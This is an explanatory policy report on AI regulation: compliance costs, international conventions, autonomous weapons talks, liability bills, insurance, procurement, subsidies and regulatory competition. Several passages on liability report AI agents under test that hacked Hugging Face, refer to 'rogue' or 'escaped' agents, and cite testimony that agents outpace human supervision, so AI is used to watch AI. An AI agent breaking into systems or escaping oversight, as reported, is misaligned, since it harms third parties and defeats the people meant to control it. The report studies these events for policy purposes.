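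Competition matters more for the companies that use AI. If a European manufacturer adopts a useful tool a year later than its Korean competitor, it may lose export orders. Fixed costs also hurt small developers. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance and checks would cost €9,000 to €14,500 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or 5% to 9% of its value. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That is about €2,000 to €3,300 per sale for a company with 100 customers, but for a start-up with one customer it is more than the price of the product.

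The best evidence of lost innovation comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found in 2022 that it had driven about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. These are serious losses, although some of the lost apps may have depended on intrusive data collection. The AI Act's high-risk duties cover far fewer products, so its effect should be smaller.

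Adoption figures do not show that regulation is the main obstacle to using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, although the same AI Act applies in both. Skills, company size and wealth probably explain more of the difference. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force, so these figures can't show what complying with them will cost.

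Differences in AI investment are also hard to attribute to regulation. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain has no general AI law, so lacking one is not enough to attract American levels of investment. A government could learn more by recording which products companies launch elsewhere but withhold from its market, and asking which rule kept them out.

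### Where countries' ethics differ and overlap

Even if these rules cost little, governments would not all choose the same ones. They disagree most where a rule would limit the state itself:

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Platforms must act on illegal content, including hate speech | The constitution protects most speech, even if false or offensive | AI services may not produce content that the state considers subversive |
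| Surveillance | Police may use live face recognition only for listed purposes | No general federal law; some cities restrict police use | Police use it widely; the limits fall mainly on companies |
| State access to data | Privacy law and courts limit access, with exceptions for national security | Agencies can compel American companies to hand over foreigners' messages | Organisations must assist intelligence work |

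American officials are unlikely to accept China's rules on political content, and China will not let a foreign body decide how it watches its citizens. The United States and the EU also disagree. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States, partly because American agencies had too much access to the data.

The rules of the EU, the United States and China overlap more where the wrongdoer is a private person or company. The EU has banned AI tools that make intimate images without consent, while a 2025 American law punishes people who publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. China's companion rules give special attention to minors. All three have rules that help against AI-assisted fraud. American regulators apply the law on automated calls to those that use cloned voices, and China and the EU require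 marks on synthetic content.

Governments also broadly agree that a person or company must be responsible for what a machine does. An employer, for example, can't escape a discrimination claim by blaming its software. Governments may have different reasons for regulating AI, though. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest before the rights of individuals among the aims of China's rules on AI companions. Governments can still share evidence on child safety or fraud even if their reasons differ.

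### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has made the broadest attempt to turn shared values into binding law. It opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people ways to complain.

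In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

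Until then, signatories only have to avoid actions that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing and can put off the domestic changes. But ratification may require a vote in parliament and new legislation, so a delay does not prove bad faith.

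The convention will have limited reach even after it takes effect. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party chooses how to deal with other private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

The treaty also has three exemptions. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still comply with international law. Research on systems not yet in use is exempt unless tests could interfere with people's rights. National defence is outside the treaty. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security exemption as a blanket one and warns of legal uncertainty. Fewer governments would probably have signed without the exemptions,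 but they leave people least protected in security and defence, where the state is most powerful.

### Autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems, so the use of AI to kill depends on the general laws of war and each country's own rules. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used limited versions for decades, such as the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can automatically fire at incoming missiles. If a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away travelling at 900 metres per second, its crew has 28 seconds to respond.

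Rivalry puts more pressure on limits on military AI than on those in any civilian field, because a country's weapons rules bind only its own forces, while a hiring law binds every company in the market. Suppose one army requires an operator to approve every drone strike and its enemy does not. If the enemy jams the radio link, the first army's drones can't attack, but the enemy's drones can keep attacking without a link. A general who expects this will resist the rule even if he shares the moral concern behind it.

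The rules that major powers have accepted are correspondingly loose. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It demands testing and senior review of many new systems but does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, a category defined partly by humans being unable to stop the weapon once it has started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China. Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is just as loose, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models shows that governments can resist stricter limits.

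Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules before a conference in November 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

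The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war (ICRC, 2026), regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The compromise gives diplomats a text to work on, but the states that objected in November can still block the result in 2028.

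Supporters could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto, backed a call for an instrument on autonomous weapons. Campaigners secured the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in a similar way. Most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not, and the treaty greatly reduced the use of mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave it because of the military threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure if it bound some countries but not their neighbours.

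The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, with limits on the rest. A government could adopt the ban on unpredictable weapons alone with little military disadvantage, since such weapons may attack the government's own troops. It could also restrict autonomous weapons to certain places, periods and targets such as missiles or tanks, and make a named commander responsible for each use. A ban on targeting people would be a greater disadvantage if the enemy's infantry didn't follow the same ban, so it is much harder to sustain without the enemy's agreement. Governments that adopt any of these limits should watch for new exceptions in wartime and for operators who approve targets faster than they could have examined them.

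## Using liability, purchasing and public money to reward safety

Bans, audits and compulsory tests work only if officials know which precautions matter. A government can instead give developers a financial reason to be careful and let them choose the precautions. It can make developers pay for the harm they cause, buy only from suppliers that meet its conditions, or fund some of the safety work itself.

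The Trump administration opposes most new rules but favors liability. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules would, but several legal experts doubt that it covers AI agents well enough.

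### Negligence and strict liability

*Panel* (Keith, 2026) lists four things a victim must prove under the law of negligence: the company owed a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable precautions, the victim suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the failure caused that injury. A careful developer therefore pays nothing even if its model does harm, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay however careful it was.

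Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, and a monitoring system costing $20 million would halve that chance. The expected harm falls from $50 million to $25 million, so the system is worth buying. Whether the company buys it under strict liability depends on how much it can pay:

| Company | Expected cost without the system | Expected cost with it | Saving | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
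| Can pay the full $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |
| Insured for the full sum, at a premium that reflects the risk | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |

The poorer company ignores any harm beyond what it can pay for, so under strict liability the system would pay for itself only if the company had at least $4 billion in assets. Under a negligence rule, $2 billion would be enough, because a company that takes the reasonable precaution is not liable.

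Negligence works fairly well for precautions that a court can easily assess, such as monitoring. Strict liability is better for decisions that judges rarely question, such as how many agents a company runs or whether it releases a model a month early. Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they have never seen.

The largest developers could pay for a $5 billion accident, but small companies that modify open-weight models could pay far less. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. However, that value depends mostly on expected profits, which a disaster could wipe out just as victims filed claims.

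### Who pays when an agent breaks in

The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, but there may be no one who intended what an AI agent did. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, while "no one could be liable under current law".

The law firm Dickinson Wright is less pessimistic in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). It points out that victims can still sue for negligence, and that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. Two lawsuits against OpenAI may clarify the law. A non-profit is suing under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and Sam Altman personally.

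Contracts can also shift the cost of an AI's mistakes to someone else. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer can limit what an agent can access but can't retrain the model, so these terms weaken the provider's incentive to fix faults that it is best placed to fix. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects more conflict over who pays.

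Two proposals in Congress deal with this problem differently. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to build reasonable safeguards for an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop a developer or an operator.

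OpenAI knew that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could hack, since it was testing that ability. A case under this bill would probably depend on whether OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were reasonable, which is hard to judge when normal practice is changing so fast. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI to watch AI (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

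Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would avoid that argument by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help victims such as Hugging Face. Careful developers would still be liable less often than careless ones because they would have fewer accidents. Crowell & Moring describe both bills as creating claims over hacking, so neither is a general remedy for harm from AI.

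Other drafts divide the bill between developers and their customers:

- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products. A business using one could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would let a victim collect the full sum from either party if both had contributed to the harm. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).
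- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products, provided they publish a model card (a summary of what a model can do and how it was tested) and key design details, PYMNTS reports. This buys transparency, but at the price of weakening the incentive to fix faults.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims now have to rely on national negligence law and on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. That directive makes developers strictly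 liable for defective software, including AI, but only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to private property, so it does not compensate a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

Liability does not delay releases, so the objection that it helps China is weaker than it is against a halt in training. Hawley argues that developers who expect to pay damages will take more care in training their agents, though many Republicans still put competition with China first (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Unpredictable lawsuits could drive small companies out of the market, which is a reason to define liability clearly.

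### Compulsory insurance

A government can require companies that are too poor to pay damages to carry insurance. The insurer then has a reason to inspect each company and to charge it less if it takes good precautions. If the insurer charged the company in the table $50 million regardless of its precautions, the monitoring system would save the company nothing, so the company wouldn't buy it.

Keith describes a panel discussion of one possible model for AI liability, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. Each operator must buy private insurance for its own site. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. But the act also caps their total liability, and a low cap for AI would bring back the problem insurance was meant to solve.

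Insurers have little past data for setting AI premiums, and the panel noted that different companies' models may share the same weakness. One flaw could then cause thousands of claims at once. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are withdrawing from the field. If no insurer will sell a policy, requiring developers to have one would amount to a ban. The government could cover losses above, say, $1 billion, but it would have to charge developers according to their risk, because free cover would subsidize carelessness.

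Common Dreams objects that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which no one could do after a catastrophe that kills millions. Weil's partial answer is for courts to add punitive damages when a model does modest harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still can. Judges would have to estimate how close the incident came to catastrophe, and the threat of punitive damages would have no effect if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself. Liability can therefore only supplement emergency powers.

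### Buying from careful suppliers

Governments are large customers and can put safety conditions in their contracts without passing a law. An agency might ask for an independent audit, access for government testers, logs of what AI agents do, and notice of any incident within 72 hours. A supplier that broke these terms could lose payment or the contract.

The conditions a government sets as a buyer can spread to private customers because making one product is often cheaper than making two. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Manufacturers had little reason to keep making a wasteful version for other customers, and the standard became common across the market. An AI developer might likewise use the same monitoring for all its customers. But it could also build a separate version for the government, so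 an agency should ask for company-wide practices where it can.

Governments have limited influence over AI companies through purchasing. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue might well give up a $200 million contract, only 1% of that revenue, to avoid an expensive condition. Agencies in a hurry may also waive their own terms, and if most contracts include waivers, the conditions are no longer working.

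The World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, from 2019, proposes that governments also promise to buy a system slightly less capable than the winner's. Suppose the winner of a race earns $10 billion and the loser nothing. If skipping a precaution raises a company's chance of winning by five percentage points, skipping it is worth $500 million. If the government's purchase guarantees the loser $4 billion, skipping it is worth $300 million. The guarantee would reduce the temptation to cut corners, but it could also attract more competitors and investment, which might speed up the race.

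### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its buying power to push an AI company to loosen its safeguards. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

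On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against companies linked to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as its own contract.

The Pentagon argued that elected governments and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans, which the law already restricted, and could not let a supplier veto an operation. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Its limit on such weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's own directive. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally purchased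 data into a detailed picture of a person's life.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, a federal judge in California blocked Trump's instruction and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another procurement law while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

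The Pentagon had a fair point about who should make military policy, and it was free to buy elsewhere. It reached a deal with OpenAI within hours. But the designation went much further than declining to buy, and other suppliers may now hesitate to set limits. Congress could leave agencies free to choose their suppliers but forbid them to penalise a company's other business because the company keeps to a published safety limit. It could also write the limits on surveillance and weapons into law, so that they would not depend on suppliers insisting on them.

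### Paying for safety work

Public spending on AI safety is far smaller than private spending on AI. Britain's AISI, one of the best-funded state institutes, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade. That is about $52 billion a year, almost 600 times AISI's budget. The comparison is rough because Anthropic will use much of this computing power to serve customers and some of it for safety research.

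If Anthropic spent 1% of that sum on safety, it would be spending almost six times AISI's budget. Conditions that change how companies spend their own money could therefore achieve more than grants. Public money is most useful for work that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as independent tests and ways to check whether a rival is complying with an agreement.

A subsidy or tax credit lowers the price of a precaution. In the example, the $20 million system would save the company that could pay only $1 billion just $5 million, so the government would have to cover at least $15 million, or 75% of the price. Ordinary research tax credits cover a much smaller share. Companies would be tempted to label routine product work as safety research, so the government should pay for specific results that outsiders can check.

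Governments can attach conditions to support they already give. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress could add safety duties in the same way. Governments can also require users of publicly owned compute to accept tests and report incidents in return for cheap access. But Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 advanced chips, while the largest private clusters have hundreds of thousands, so conditions on public compute mainly affect universities and start-ups.

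### When subsidies and cheap compute backfire

Economic models suggest that it matters who receives public money for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

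An AI provider and the government agencies that use its product can both collect data for safety training. Each unit of the provider's data is worth less to an agency because it is less closely suited to that agency's work. If an agency wants the equivalent of 150 units of its own data and the provider's contribution is worth 100, the agency adds 50. If a regulator then makes the provider raise its contribution to 120, the agency adds only 30 and the total stays the same. The total rises only when the provider's contribution passes 150. A rule that requires less than this can still save money, because one provider does work that every agency would otherwise repeat, but it won't make the product safer.

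Subsidies follow the same logic. A subsidy to the agencies raises overall safety while they are still adding data of their own, but once the provider does all the work, the subsidy has to go to the provider. Minimum safety standards for the finished product and fines for accidents also raise investment if they are high enough, but they cut profits and may slow adoption.

Tsoy assumes a single provider, similar firms and perfect enforcement, and he leaves out catastrophic risk. His results therefore apply to faulty chatbots but have little bearing on escaped agents.

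*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers racing to build a dangerous technology, each buying compute and deciding how much to spend on safety. If the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only when extra resources increase performance faster than they increase safety. Cheap public compute would then make a disaster more likely, though it would reduce the risk if extra resources increased safety faster. Nobody has reliably measured which condition holds for frontier models.

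A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster as low as the government likes. Smaller subsidies are less dependable. They usually reduce the danger if the developer is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often increase it if the developer is only slightly more worried. One plausible reason is that a small subsidy brings the developer level with its rivals and makes the race closer, whereas a large one puts it far enough ahead to slow down and work on safety. To use this result, a government would have to know which developer was the most careful, and it couldn't rely on applicants' own claims. Backing one company so heavily would also give it great power over the market.

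### Which levers reach foreign developers

| Lever | Foreign developer that sells in the country | Foreign developer that stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Yes, if it or its importer has assets there | Rarely |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, as a condition of sale | No |
| Purchasing conditions | Only if it wants public contracts | No |
| Subsidies, tax credits and public compute | Usually only through a local branch | No |
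| Published safety research | Yes, if it uses the results | Yes, if it uses the results |

A victim who wins in an American court may never collect from a Chinese company with no American assets. The EU's product liability rules partly solve this by letting victims claim from the importer or the developer's representative in the EU. Insurance can also give victims someone to collect from. Many countries require large oil tankers to carry proof of insurance before they enter port, so victims of a spill don't have to pursue a distant shipowner. A government could require the same of any company that sells access to a frontier model, though it couldn't enforce this against someone who downloads an open-weight model from abroad.

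A government may want to share the safety research it funds even with a rival country, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too. But some safety research also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots a commercial success. Before a method is published, funding agencies should therefore ask whether it would mainly help a rival make its models safer or more useful.

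## Preventing countries from undercutting one another's rules

A developer that dislikes one country's audits or liability rules may be able to move its work to another, and governments worry about losing that work. Economists call it regulatory competition when governments use their rules to attract or keep business. It becomes a race to the bottom if governments weaken their rules in response to one another and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which governments choose how strict to make their laws instead of how fast to develop AI.

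The competition can also make rules stricter. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, because California's strict limits on car exhaust had spread to other places that wanted to trade with it or copy it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described how EU rules spread through companies that sell in Europe, which she named the Brussels effect.

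A country's rule is harder to avoid if it applies to products sold there rather than products made there. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $50 million a year. If the rule covers models trained in the country, the developer will train them elsewhere whenever moving costs less than that. If it covers models sold in the country, where the developer earns $400 million a year, moving the laboratory saves nothing, and the developer will obey rather than give up the $400 million.

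A developer that takes a precaution to comply with one country's rules may still drop it in other countries. If dropping it would save $30 million a year but maintaining a second version of the model would cost $40 million, the developer will sell the safer version everywhere. If the second version would cost only $10 million, foreign customers will get the less safe one. A company can switch off a feature in one country at little cost, but removing a precaution built into training would require a second training run. Developers are therefore more likely to apply a country's training rules worldwide than its rules on features.

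### Evidence from pollution, banking and privacy

The American Clean Air Act offers a good test of whether companies flee strict rules. From the 1970s, it regulated factories more strictly in counties whose air failed national standards. The economist Michael Greenstone used 1.75 million factory records to compare polluting industries in those counties with the same industries in cleaner ones. He found in 2002 that the strictly regulated counties had lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years relative to the others. Some of the work had moved to other American counties, so the country as a whole lost less.

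Moves abroad were smaller. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that the act led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, where pollution rules were generally weaker. However, David Konisky found that between 1985 and 2000 American states adjusted their enforcement of three federal pollution laws in response to competing states' enforcement, sometimes upwards as well as downwards.

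The longest-running deliberate attempt to stop undercutting is in banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. A bank with less capital can lend more cheaply but fails more easily, and in the 1980s American banks complained that Japanese rivals had this advantage. In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a standard and implicitly threatened to make foreign banks meet it to operate in New York and London. A year later the Basel Committee, then made up of regulators from 12 countries including Japan, adopted a common minimum for capital of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion in ordinary company loans needed $8 billion in capital.

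The average ratio at major banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a study for the committee. The study was inconclusive about how much of the rise the accord had caused. Later versions of the accord let large banks estimate risk with their own models. When the committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans in 2013, their estimates differed so much that a bank with a benchmark ratio of 10% might have reported anything from 8% to 12%.

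Delays also spread between countries. In January 2025 Britain's bank regulator postponed the newest Basel rules until 2027, citing uncertainty about when the United States would adopt its version.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, reduced the supply of apps and lowered investment in European technology companies relative to those elsewhere. It also made data more expensive to use. Mert Demirer and three colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the European firms stored 26% less data after the law took effect. The law also changed behaviour abroad. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after, and found that websites cut their links to outside firms such as advertisers, even where the law did not bind them. Google lost less business than its smaller competitors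 and gained market share.

These results suggest that a costly AI rule would drive some work abroad, though probably not most of it. Developers can rent chips in another country without moving their staff, so AI training is easier to relocate than steelmaking, but few countries have enough chips and electricity for the largest training runs. The banking case is perhaps the most relevant. Governments can agree on a common minimum when a large market is at stake, but they also need a common way to measure compliance, and one major country's delay can give the others an excuse to wait.

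### The European postponement

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The European Parliament approved the resulting law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and national governments approved it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

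The duties for hiring, credit, policing and similar uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments also give companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover some privileges that only smaller firms had before, including lower maximum fines, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

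Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the Omnibus spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness. The Commission's main argument was more practical. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that the EU is not backing down, but that companies need finished standards and guidelines first. This is a good reason for some delay, because a company that has to test its software before the standards are final may pay for the work twice. Many national authorities were also behind schedule, and Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that both member states and industry doubted that regulators would be ready.

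But the delay also creates lasting exemptions. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards. Because the test applies to each type and model, the Dutch company with the hiring software could start selling it in November 2027 and go on selling the same model for years without meeting the new duties. This gives companies a reason to launch before the duties begin and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

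The Omnibus is still a weak example of a race to the bottom, because it added the two bans on abusive images, strengthened enforcement, and left the rules for frontier models in force. National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. Legislators also set fixed dates instead of making the duties depend on when standards are finished, so slow standard-setters can't extend the delay by themselves. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

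### The American orders

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review the measures they had taken under Biden's order, citing American leadership in AI as the reason.

The best argument for revoking the order is that Congress never voted on its reporting duty, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law passed to secure military supplies. Trump later called the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry", which is less convincing because the duty applied to a handful of rich companies and did not stop them from releasing anything. With the revocation, the government lost the compulsory reports on unreleased models. The order had lasted less than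 15 months, which shows how easily a new president can undo an executive order.

Trump's order of 11 December 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was aimed at the states. He wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that companies could not win it under "50 discordant" state standards. He also objected that some state laws forced ideological bias into models or regulated businesses beyond the state's borders. The order used several kinds of pressure:

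- The attorney general had to set up a task force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on states not passing such laws or not enforcing them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider whether federal rules could override state ones.

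The patchwork argument has some merit. Broadband Breakfast reports that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. A small company can't easily follow them all. The argument is weaker for frontier safety, because California's and New York's laws are similar and cover only a few large developers, and a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's.

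CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

In Colorado, such pressure may have worked before any judge ruled. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, the governor signed a lighter replacement based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal campaign was probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 after local businesses complained.

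### Preemption, as a floor or a ceiling

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it displaces, and courts can also set aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal law. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the December order directs officials to sue states, withhold money from them and draft legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the Federal Trade Commission has no power to preempt state laws either.

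Congress can make a national rule a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. Suppose that a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident:

| State's own deadline | Deadline under a federal ceiling | Deadline under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| None | 15 days | 15 days |

Both versions stop a state from attracting developers with laxer rules. A ceiling also stops a state from responding to a new danger before Congress does.

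The FRONTIER Act's sponsors first proposed, in a June draft, to block for three years every state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that courts would read this phrase broadly. He cited a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the draft could have blocked Texas's ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

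The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the version introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchasing. But the sponsors dropped the three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent. It would also cover developers that have few duties under the bill. Federal law would not require the laboratory that spent $12 billion and sold nothing to publish a safety framework, and no state could require one.

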